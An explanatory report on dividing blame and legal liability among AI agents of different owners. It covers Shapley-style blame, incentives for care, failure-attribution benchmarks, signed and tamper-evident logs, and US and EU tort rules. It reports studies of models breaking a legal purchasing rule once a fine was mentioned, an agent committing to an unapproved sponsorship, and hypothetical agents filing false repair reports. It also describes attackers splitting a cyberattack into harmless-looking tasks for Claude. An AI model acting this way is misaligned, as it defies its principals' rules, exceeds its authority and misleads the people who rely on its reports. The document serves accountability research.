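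In a simulation, one agent steered a figure across a grid where some squares carried penalties, and another could override its moves by accepting a penalty. The overriding agent relied on a model of its partner, whose accuracy the researchers varied. It acted best when the model was correct, so its blame should have been lowest then. Its blame was lowest then under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. An agent trying to minimise its Shapley blame would therefore have done better with an inaccurate model of its partner.

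### Giving agents the benefit of the doubt

An investigator may not know exactly how each agent behaves, only which kinds of behaviour fit the evidence. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that calculating blame from a single best estimate typically over-blamed an agent, and more so as uncertainty grew. They propose a principle called Blackstone consistency, under which an agent should never get more blame because the investigator lacks information. It is named after the jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To follow the principle, the investigator calculates each agent's blame under every plausible account of how the agents behave and uses the lowest figure.

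Suppose it is unclear whether C sent an alert about the invoice. If it did, A could have avoided the loss alone, and the Shapley value assigns all $12,000 to A. If it did not, A's share is $8,000, and B and C have shares of $2,000 each. Assigning each agent the lower of its two possible shares gives $8,000 to A and nothing to B or C, which leaves $4,000 of the loss unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that blaming agents too little can encourage bad behaviour. This method could also give an owner a reason to keep poor records, since doubt can only reduce the agent's blame.

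### Agents that react to each other

If one agent had acted differently, other agents might also have seen and done different things. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this for agents that each observe only part of the situation. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin sees which drink has the antidote and poisons the other, and the victim dies.

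The usual test lets us hold the assassin's choice of the wine fixed. Putting the antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard counts as a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The new definition does not count the bodyguard as a cause, because changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim.

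Planning further misdeeds can also reduce an agent's degree of responsibility. An assassin who poisons a victim's water has a degree of 1. But if the assassin would have tried again after failing to poison it, two actions would have to change to save the victim, so the degree falls to 1/2. The 2022 paper's measure is 1 in both cases.

The researchers tested the definitions on simulated card games between two teams of two. When they corrected the older definitions for such problems, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the measure. Even a simple five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 minimal explanations of why a team had not won. The new degrees still do not necessarily add up to 1, and the calculation assumes full knowledge of how the agents decide.

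Mu and Najib divide a different total, and prove that the agents' shares always sum to the avoidable part of the risk. In their example of two cars on snow, the shares are 0.64 and 0.24, which sum to 0.88 instead of 1. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that neither car could stop even if both braked (0.2 × 0.6), and neither car is responsible for that part. Mu and Najib also describe agents that subtract a penalty for blame from their reward, and show how to calculate strategies such that no agent would gain by changing only its own. They illustrate this with worked examples and do not test it on actual agents.

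### Making care worthwhile

A division of blame that adds up can still fail to encourage care. Suppose two agents with different owners can each take care at a cost of 6, for example by checking the terms of a deal. A bad deal causes a harm of 100.

| Careful agents | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| One | 0.15 | 15 | 6 | 21 |
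| Both | 0.05 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

The best overall outcome is for both agents to take care, but suppose they always split losses equally. If one agent is careful, the other can reduce the expected harm by 10 by taking care too, but half of that benefit goes to its counterpart. It would spend 6 to save 5, so it doesn't take care. If its counterpart is careless, taking care saves it 7.5, which is more than the 6 it spends. One agent being careful and the other careless is therefore a stable outcome. The careful one then loses 13.5, including the 6 spent on care, and the careless one loses 7.5.

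No other fixed split solves this. If its counterpart takes care, an agent that bears a share *s* of every loss saves 10*s* by taking care too, so it needs a share of more than 60 per cent for care to be worthwhile. The two agents cannot both bear that much of the same loss. If each paid the full 100, both would take care without anyone having to observe them, but together they would pay 200 for a harm of 100 and would have a strong reason to hide the harm.

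For the payments to add up and still reward care, they must depend on what each agent did. Suppose an agent pays the whole loss if it alone was careless, and the agents otherwise split the loss equally. If the other agent is careful, an agent expects to pay 15 if it is careless and 8.5 if it takes care, including the cost of care. If the other agent is careless, the figures are 15 and 6, so taking care is better in both cases. Legal fault rules use a similar principle.

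The Shapley value would also work here. When one agent is careless, 10 of the expected harm of 15 is avoidable, and the Shapley value assigns all 10 to that agent. If the agents split the unavoidable 5 equally, an agent loses 12.5 by being careless and 8.5 by being careful. The Shapley value therefore rewards care here, but it does not in every case.

The fault rule needs a standard of care that both agents know in advance, such as the purchase rule's dated confirmation. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when blame depends only on results. One driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by driving differently. The other keeps to the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based on results gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

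Someone must also be able to tell who met the standard, but they need not always be right. In this example, care is still the better choice if, when exactly one agent was careless, the investigator blames the wrong one less than 43 per cent of the time. More expensive precautions require better evidence. If care cost 9 instead of 6, the limit would fall to 23 per cent, although it would still be best overall for both agents to take care.

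In a marketplace, customer complaints may be the only evidence of a false claim. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests reputation penalties for language-model sellers that make false claims. One rule tolerated a normal level of complaints and penalised every complaint above it. When a seller was told to exploit that tolerance, this rule restrained it better than one that reacted only when complaints reached a threshold. Even a good penalty failed when false claims were barely more likely than honest ones to draw complaints.

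### Does blame change what an AI agent does?

These calculations assume that an agent wants to avoid paying. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how twelve language models responded to penalties when buying office supplies for a company. The law required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement firmly and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models always complied.

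When the researchers then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400, compliance fell to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 per cent for Gemma 4, while five models still always complied. For some models, the fine seems to have turned a prohibition into a price. In an earlier study, fining parents for collecting their children late from day care similarly led more of them to be late. When the instructions called certification optional but said that a $7,200 fine was likely, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18 per cent of the time, even though breaking the rule would probably have cost more than it saved.

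Putting an agent's liability in its instructions could therefore backfire with some models, though others may respond as the theory assumes. In Malenfant's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol checked for dangers only when its own share of the benefit exceeded the cost. If it treated liability the same way, it would take care under the fault rule but not under equal splitting.

The evidence from group games is weaker. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a game in which four players choose how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. People cooperate more in this game when players can punish each other, but the language models did not revise their beliefs about the other players during the game, so a punishment in one round might not change what they did in the next. These were small models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, so newer ones may behave differently.

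A penalty after a deal affects a language model only if someone puts it in the model's instructions or memory, or uses it to train the model. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards each agent in a team partly according to its Shapley value. One aim of such methods is to prevent what *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents, which contribute little and rely on the others. But if an improvement raises an agent's Shapley blame, as it did for D, training on that blame could discourage the improvement.

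The agent's principal has to pay in any case, and can choose a different model. Across all the conditions that Okamoto and colleagues tested, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent between models. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance, so a principal would have to test models on its own rules. The principal could also have ordinary software carry out the precaution, as in the purchase rule. The incentive would then work even if only the principal responded to blame.

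## Can the agent at fault be found in the records?

Before an insurer can charge the owner of a careless agent, someone has to identify that agent. For teams of language-model agents, researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and the step that caused a failed run. The evidence is the record of the run, also called a trace or log, which lists each agent's actions in order.

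Suppose a company asks its team of agents what 40 office chairs will cost, including delivery. The supplier's page lists the chairs at $95 each and delivery at $200, so the right answer is $4,000. A shortened record might look like this:

| Step | Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The user's question | Asks the search agent for the prices and the checker to compare them with the supplier's page |
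| 2 | Search agent | The planner's request and the supplier's page | $59 a chair, $200 for delivery |
| 3 | Calculator | The search agent's prices | 40 × 59 + 200 = $2,560 |
| 4 | Checker | The planner's request, the prices and the total | Replies that the figures are correct, without opening the page |
| 5 | Writer | The approved total | Tells the user that the chairs will cost $2,560 |

Real records contain much more. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that includes the agents' standing instructions and, for each step, everything the agent received, its reply and the raw results of any tool it used. Many logs, however, keep only the outputs. An investigator with only the last column of the table would see the price of $59 but not the supplier's page, so they could not tell whether the search agent had misread the page or the page itself was wrong.

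### Different definitions name different agents

One common definition of the root cause is the earliest error whose correction would have reversed the failure. In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the test is to replace one action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and run the team again from that point. If the run now succeeds, the action was a decisive error. In the chair example, the root cause is the search agent's misreading. Correcting the checker's step would also have saved the run, so both errors pass this counterfactual test, and the definition selects the earlier one.

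Chen and colleagues look instead for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. A mistake doesn't count as that point if a later agent has the job of catching it. By this definition the checker is at fault, because the run was still recoverable until the checker approved the figures. If the planner had not asked anyone to check, the search agent would be at fault. The answer therefore depends on how the team had divided responsibility in advance.

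It also depends on what counts as a possible recovery. In the formal version of the definition, failure is inevitable once every valid continuation of the run fails. Taken literally, this could clear the checker of fault too, because the writer might have opened the supplier's page without being asked.

A definition can also allow several agents to be at fault. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause of a failure as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of error. In the example, the set contains the search agent and the checker, but not the calculator or the writer, which worked correctly with the figures they had.

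A developer who looks only for the earliest error would fix the search agent and might keep a checker that checks nothing.

### How often do methods find the right agent and step?

Most studies use Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It contains 184 failed runs on research questions that require web searches and reasoning, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). In 126 of them, software assembled the team automatically for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. Runs average about 9 steps for the automatically assembled teams and about 52 for Magentic-One. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step in each run.

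A method's agent-level accuracy is the percentage of runs in which it identifies the labelled agent, and its step-level accuracy is the percentage in which it identifies the exact step. The table gives both.

| Method | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step | Designed team: agent | Designed team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
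| Whole record in one prompt | 67.5 | 39.7 | 62.1 | 3.4 |
| RAFFLES | 65.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 36.2 |
| CoLFA | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, works out which steps used information from which others and follows errors through these links. It then shortlists up to four suspects and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. These results come from GPT-4o, an older model, which did not receive the correct answers to the research questions.

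The last three rows come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gave it the correct answers. RAFFLES repeatedly proposes a culprit and evaluates the proposal. CoLFA, the paper's own method, traces handovers and repeated details back from the final result. In the chair example, it could trace the total of $2,560 back to the calculator and the figure of 59 back to the search agent. It then shows the model the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline, using about a fifth as much text as RAFFLES.

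Over all 184 runs, the best current methods find the labelled agent in about 70 per cent of cases and the exact step in about 47 per cent. The benchmark's original step-level results were clearly lower, at about 26 and 9 per cent on its two sets. The ranking of the best methods is less certain, because on the designed team's runs RAFFLES found 21 of the 58 steps, while EMFA and CoLFA each found 19.

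Results also vary between studies of the same method. CHIEF, which builds a causal graph of the run, has a published step-level accuracy of 29 per cent on the designed team's runs. Jin and colleagues measured 24 per cent with a different model, and Luo and colleagues measured 14 and 10 per cent with two other models.

Failures are harder to trace in longer runs. Luo and colleagues also tested their own method and eight earlier ones on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. This time they did not give the methods the correct answers. The best step-level accuracy was 23.6 per cent, or 36 per cent when counting guesses within five steps of the label as correct. The best agent-level accuracy was 54 per cent.

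More complete records make it easier to find the agent at fault. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs from three systems, one of which was a single agent with separate planning and tool-using parts. An investigating agent based on GPT-4o identified the responsible agent in 66 per cent of cases and the responsible step in 30 per cent. When the researchers removed the inputs and the information about the team, these figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent.

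They also let the investigator rerun a failed task with a suspected step corrected and watch the next three steps. They did not require the whole task to succeed, because a badly designed team may fail again for other reasons. The reruns raised step-level accuracy only to 33 per cent.

Investigators do better with simpler questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested language models that sort failures on a software benchmark by cause, including whether the agent or a defective task was at fault. The best model, which could run the code and tests, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

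### Why planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and then inserted an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the origin of the failure is known.

On the text runs, two recent methods find the planted step about 91 per cent of the time. ReCast learns from a language model's internal activity as the model reads the record. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method that compares the words and characters in different steps.

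ReCast and RecordRoute both do far worse on natural failures than on planted ones. ReCast's step-level accuracy ranges from 27 to 45 per cent, depending on the set, and RecordRoute's is 27 per cent on Chen and colleagues' runs. This may be partly because RecordRoute could learn from thousands of planted failures but only about two hundred natural ones.

The planted errors may also be recognisable by their form. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task, RecordRoute still found 87 per cent of the planted steps, so it can hardly have relied on analysing what was wrong with the agents' reasoning. On types of agent software absent from its training, it found 49.0 per cent of the steps, compared with 49.4 per cent for always choosing the last step.

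ASCon's accuracy drops similarly. Jiang and colleagues trained it on TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs that *AgenTracer* built by replaying runs and inserting faults. On new runs from that collection, it identified the agent at fault in 81 per cent of cases and the faulty step in 63 per cent. On Who&When, without further training, the figures were 46 and 20 per cent. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step-level accuracy on Who&When rose from 22 to 43 per cent when it received ASCon's output along with the record.

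A simple rule can also score well because of how a dataset's labels are distributed. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied an agent that handled airline and retail customers. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the record, was right in 67 to 96 per cent of the agent's failed runs, but it is right less than 1 per cent of the time on the automatic teams' runs in Who&When. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.

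### What the labels leave out

Outside the planted sets, a method usually counts as "correct" when it agrees with people. The three experts who labelled the runs of Chen and colleagues did not always agree at first. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so the final labels don't show the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also found that at least 21 per cent of the failures in the Who&When benchmark cannot be reliably attributed from the outputs alone, which are all it provides.

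Labels that name the earliest error don't identify the agents that should have caught it. In the chair example, a method that named the checker would be marked wrong. Aegis-Bench, a collection of more than 9,000 runs, allows for several faulty agents in each run. Jiang and colleagues measured performance on it with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a method flags most of the faulty agents and few of the others. ASCon scored 86 for finding the faulty agents, but only 32 when it also had to match each one with its type of error.

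Sometimes no step made the failure inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for an action after which the customer's task could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. Naagarajan and Streif label the point where it gave up, but this is a convention. A monitoring agent that never sends an alert poses the same problem, because its failure is spread over every step at which it could have acted.

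Most of these failures are wrong answers or unfinished tasks inside one team, whose owner has the records. They are not harms to outsiders, so they give only a rough idea of how well an investigator could assign liability. The best methods' answers on Who&When differ from the label about 30 per cent of the time. In the previous section's example of two agents, liability assigned with that error rate could make the cheaper precaution worthwhile but not the more expensive one. A dispute between companies is likely to be harder to investigate, because each company has only part of the record.

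### When the record is split between companies

Suppose the chair price comes from the supplier's own agent. The buyer's agent accepts a quote, and the supplier later invoices the buyer for $95 a chair. The buyer's log shows a quote of $59, but the supplier's log shows $95. Either company could have edited its log, and neither log shows what the other company's agent received before it acted.

To find someone accountable for the quote, an investigator must establish which agent sent it, which organisation runs that agent, and whether the organisation had authorised it to quote prices. Attribution fails if any of these facts is missing, which can happen when an agent passes part of its work to another company's agent, an owner disappears and returns under a new name, or a company deletes its logs. Verifiable identity, signed records and tamper-evident logs each address a different part of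 the problem.

Verifiable identity connects an agent to its owner. A body that both sides trust checks who runs the agent and issues a certificate that links the owner to a public key. The agent's software signs messages with the matching private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Websites identify themselves to browsers in much the same way. A dishonest owner can still hold a certificate, and an owner with a bad reputation could start a new company and apply again. The certifying body could make this harder by asking for a deposit or checking who controls the company.

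Signed records show what the agents sent each other. If the supplier's agent signs its quote and the buyer keeps a copy, the buyer cannot change $95 to $59 without invalidating the signature. If the signed quote is for $59, the supplier cannot credibly deny quoting that price unless someone else had access to its key.

Much of the relevant evidence, such as what an agent read before it replied, never leaves the company. A tamper-evident log makes it harder to alter this evidence later without detection. Each entry includes a short fingerprint, called a hash, that software computes from the previous entry's contents. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could recompute all the later hashes to hide a change, so it must regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the marketplace. It then cannot rewrite the earlier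 entries without creating a mismatch with the outsider's copy.

The outsider doesn't need to see the log, so the company can keep its prompts and prices confidential unless there is a dispute. Someone could work out a short entry, such as a price, by computing the fingerprints of all likely values and seeing which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry.

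However, a tamper-evident log can be incomplete or false from the start. If the supplier's agent never records the $59 quote, all the fingerprints still match. The buyer's signed copy would reveal this omission, but an internal step may have no outside copy. A marketplace could require its members to exchange signed receipts and keep logs, but in an open environment nobody can impose this on both sides.

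### What a signature does and does not prove

If the signature method is secure, a valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not prove that the message is true or that the agent's principal wanted to send it. It also does not prove when the message was signed, unless a trusted outsider added the time. If an attacker takes control of an agent through hidden instructions, the agent's messages still carry valid signatures.

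A signed reply from the checker saying that the figures are correct would be weak evidence that it had checked them. A dated receipt from the supplier's website would show that someone had requested the page, but not that the checker had compared the prices.

The dated confirmation in the purchase rule is better evidence if the buyer's access-management system signs it. As long as the system works and its signing key is safe, the signature shows that the system compared the price with the current limit. It doesn't show whether the limit was sensible or the goods were what the buyer needed.

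## Who is liable when agents of different owners cause harm together?

After investigators establish which agents failed, a court still has to decide who pays. Courts already have several rules for harms with more than one cause, and an example shows how they differ.

Suppose company A uses an AI agent to manage a building. When a pipe breaks, the agent hires company B, a plumbing firm, through B's own agent. B's agent reports that the repair is finished when it isn't. A's agent turns the water back on, and a leak alarm goes off, but A's agent leaves the water running for an hour. The water destroys $100,000 worth of belongings in the house next door. A court finds A 70 per cent at fault and B 30 per cent, but B is insolvent and can pay nothing.

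### What the neighbour has to prove

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the neighbour has to sue the companies. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the neighbour to show that a company breached its duty to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". If both companies had been careful and the flood had happened anyway, the neighbour would have no negligence claim and would bear the whole loss.

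Causation is simple here, because either company could have prevented the damage. If each failure had been enough by itself to cause the damage, neither company would count as a cause under the counterfactual test. US courts usually avoid that result by asking whether each failure was a substantial factor in the harm.

Carelessness by a company is harder to define when its software acted. Gabison and Xian describe three possible grounds for a claim in the United States. Negligent selection means the company chose an agent without checking that it suited the task. Negligent supervision means it failed to monitor or control the agent. Under vicarious liability, the company is liable for the agent's acts even if it was careful itself, as an employer is for an employee's, but only if it has enough control over the work. In the example, A's agent chose B, rather than anyone at A. Gabison and Xian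 expect a claim about such a choice would more likely be for negligent supervision.

### When the victim was careless too

Suppose the neighbour had left a basement hatch open, which let the water in. The court now puts 20 per cent of the fault on the neighbour, 56 per cent on A and 24 per cent on B.

A few US states still use the old rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant who was at all careless recovers nothing. Most now apply comparative negligence, which reduces the award by the claimant's share of the fault, so the neighbour could claim $80,000. Many of these states also refuse any award once the claimant's share passes about half.

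The last-clear-chance doctrine softens contributory negligence by letting a careless claimant recover in full from a defendant who had the last clear opportunity to prevent the harm and did not take it. The neighbour was out and could no longer close the hatch, while A's agent had an hour after the alarm to turn off the water, so A would owe the full $100,000. But if the alarm had gone to B's agent, and only B could have shut off the water, B would have had the last chance. The neighbour's carelessness would then block the claim against A, and the claim against B would be worthless.

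The last clear chance doctrine focuses on the latest failure, whereas failure attribution usually focuses on the earliest, which here is B's false report. Most US states that adopted comparative negligence dropped it as a separate rule, but a court can still assign more fault to whoever had the last opportunity to avoid the harm.

### When one company cannot pay

In the original case, the neighbour did nothing wrong. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so A pays $70,000 and the neighbour never recovers the other $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour may collect the whole loss from either company. A pays $100,000 and has a right to recover $30,000 from B, but B is insolvent and cannot pay. If both companies could pay, each would end up bearing its own share under either rule. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the neighbour or the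 solvent company bears the risk that the other company cannot pay.

Joint and several liability can be hard on a party with a small share of the fault. If A were the insolvent company, B would owe $100,000 although it was only 30 per cent at fault. As a compromise, California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as the neighbour's belongings, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. Some other states divide an insolvent party's share among everyone else who was at fault. In the open-hatch example, A and the neighbour would divide B's unpaid 24 per cent in proportion to their own shares of 56 and 20 per cent.

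The table shows how much the neighbour would recover from A.

| Rule | Neighbour not at fault | Neighbour 20 per cent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence, joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| The same, but A had the last clear chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $70,000 | $56,000 |
| Comparative negligence, missing share spread | $100,000 | $73,700 |
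| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $100,000 | $80,000 |

Judges and juries set the percentages by weighing each side's conduct, without a formula such as the Shapley value.

### What AB 316 rules out

Company A might argue that nobody there decided to leave the water running. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill AB 316 describes this concern. Tort law allows a defence when harm comes from an independent cause, and a defendant might claim that its own AI system was that cause.

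California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 added with effect from 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

In the example, A could not excuse itself by blaming its own agent, but it could argue that B's false report makes B 30 per cent responsible. The section creates no new ground for a claim, so the neighbour still has to prove negligence or rely on another rule.

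Anita Srinivasan, in a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that the section does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact. On a plain reading, they all lose it, since each developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. The bigger gap is the lack of a rule for dividing the loss between them.

### The EU's product liability rules

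Product liability requires that a product was defective, but usually not that anyone was careless. It could let the neighbour claim against someone able to pay, such as the developer of one of the agents.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to a correction that the EU published in May 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers earlier products.

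A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An agent might therefore be defective if it accepts other agents' reports without checking them, since some false reports are foreseeable.

If a defect in A's agent caused the damage, its developer owes the neighbour the full $100,000. B's contribution to the damage does not reduce this amount, although a court may reduce it for the neighbour's own fault. If both agents are defective, the neighbour can hold both developers jointly and severally liable, and a developer that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so A could be liable as one. If all the liable companies are insolvent,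 EU countries may choose to compensate victims through a special scheme.

The directive also makes it easier to bring a claim about a complicated product. Once the neighbour has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its agent's logs. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

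But the directive would not help with many of the deals that AI agents make. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. The neighbour's household belongings qualify. A company that lost $100,000 because two agents agreed a bad contract, or a consumer who lost only money, would have to rely on contract law or negligence.

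### Reporting incidents in the EU

Liability rules apply only after someone makes a claim, so regulators also require companies to report incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on this duty in September 2025.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that each incident is caused by a single system and a single event. In one of its examples, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to each other until prices rose, although the sellers had not explicitly coordinated. In another, attackers split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, so no single task was clearly reportable. The paper argues that the guidance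 should recognise that interactions between AI systems can cause incidents, and should let users, researchers and whistleblowers report them.

The criticism is strongest for gradual harms like the rise in fuel prices, where each provider might see only an algorithm that was working normally. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", so a provider may have to report an accident even if another company's agent contributed. But two providers could each report their own part of the same accident without knowing about the other's.

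The European Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. A later Commission document listed the guidance as still in preparation, and no final version appears to have been published. The reporting duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published amendments to the AI Act that delay some duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets* reports that the obligations for one list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Incident reporting for high-risk systems may therefore have little practical effect before those dates.

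### Proposals for dividing liability

Some lawyers doubt that AI needs new liability rules. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents are largely similar to traditional products and that existing law needs only targeted changes. For example, courts already deal with uncertain causation in medical cases, where it may be unclear how a treatment affected a patient's recovery.

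The flood partly supports this view, since the existing rules give an answer in every version of the case. However, a court can apply them only if it knows which companies were involved and what their agents did. Srinivasan sees establishing these facts as the main difficulty. A manufacturer normally chooses its components in advance, whereas an agent can choose other companies' agents while working, and often nobody records what passed between them. Srinivasan would require a log of every handover between agents and a verifiable link from each agent to its developer. Legislators could then choose among joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a presumption against one developer.

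Joint and several liability protects victims best, because the neighbour needs only one solvent defendant and does not have to prove how much of the damage each company caused. The rule also encourages companies to deal only with agents whose owners have insurance. However, this could make it hard for small firms to take part, and a company may have to pay for the failure of an agent it did not choose and could not inspect. Company A would also still need good records to recover B's share.

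Proportional fault limits each company's payment to its own share, but it leaves the neighbour $30,000 short. A company could also exploit the rule by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. The rule encourages care only if courts can usually tell which company was careless.

A rebuttable presumption would make the developer of the orchestrating agent primarily responsible unless the developer proved otherwise. The orchestrating agent receives a request, splits it into tasks and delegates them to other agents. In the example this is A's agent, so its developer would have to pay unless it could show, for instance, that B's false report was the main cause of the flood.

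This would give the neighbour an obvious party to sue and the developer a reason to build in logs and checks on other agents. Gabison and Xian describe a similar argument for making AI providers liable in general. Users may be unable to recognise a defect or change how an agent works, so the provider can often prevent an accident at lower cost.

The developer, however, did not choose B and may not know how A uses the agent. Gabison and Xian note that providers may resist liability for uses they cannot anticipate. They suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable by default. Such a contract could settle how A and the developer share the damages, but it could not reduce what either owes the neighbour, who never agreed to it.

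The presumption also does not fit agents that deal with each other as equals. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, neither delegates work to the other, so there is no orchestrating agent.

### Liability that depends on the interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that liability depend on how the person and the agent interacted. If the person controls every step and uses the AI as a tool, ordinary product law would apply. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability for a harmful method would then tend to fall on whoever developed or deployed the agent. If the agent replaces the person's goal with one that nobody gave it, the person would not be liable and the developer would be strictly liable.

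In one of Yao's examples, taken from news reports in March 2026, a user asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats this as an unapproved means to an approved goal. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could commit to such a deal without a spending limit or a confirmation. The user might share the fault if they had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

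This approach links liability to precautions that engineers can build and courts can check. Under Yao's standard of care, an agent must describe any irreversible, costly or legally important action and get approval before taking it. Whoever controls the logs must also preserve them, and a court could hold missing logs against that party. Unlike Blackstone consistency, this gives companies no reason to keep poor records.

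But a court might struggle to tell a bad method from a new goal. If A's agent ignored the alarm to avoid paying for an emergency call, it may have chosen a bad way to manage the building, or it may have put saving money ahead of the goal it was given. Yao's classification depends on whether the log connects the harmful step to the original goal, but an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

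The comparison with contractors is also open to dispute. Gabison and Xian assume instead that principals have enough control over their agents to be vicariously liable. A would then be liable for its agent's failure to turn off the water. Under Yao's assumption, A might not be liable if it had only used the agent, in which case the neighbour would have to claim from the agent's developer.

Yao's framework divides responsibility between a user and a developer, so it does not settle how to divide a loss between two owners. In the flood, a court could apply the framework separately to A's agent and B's agent, but the court would still have to choose either joint and several liability or proportional fault.

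### Recent collisions and inquiries

No known court ruling, settlement or official investigation from 2025 or 2026 concerns automated systems with different owners that harmed each other or jointly harmed a third party.

CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon* reports that two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit each other in San Francisco on 6 December 2025 and blocked a third. VICE's *Two Waymo Robotaxis Crashed Into Each Other, Confusing a Third Waymo* reports that the two were trying to turn round in a dead end at the same time. Waymo owned and operated all three cars, so there was no other owner to dispute liability for the damage.

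A crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 also involved two Waymo cars. A car travelling at speed hit one of them and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, and police opened an investigation. Both Waymo cars had already stopped at a junction, so the crash provides little evidence about how automated cars deal with each other.

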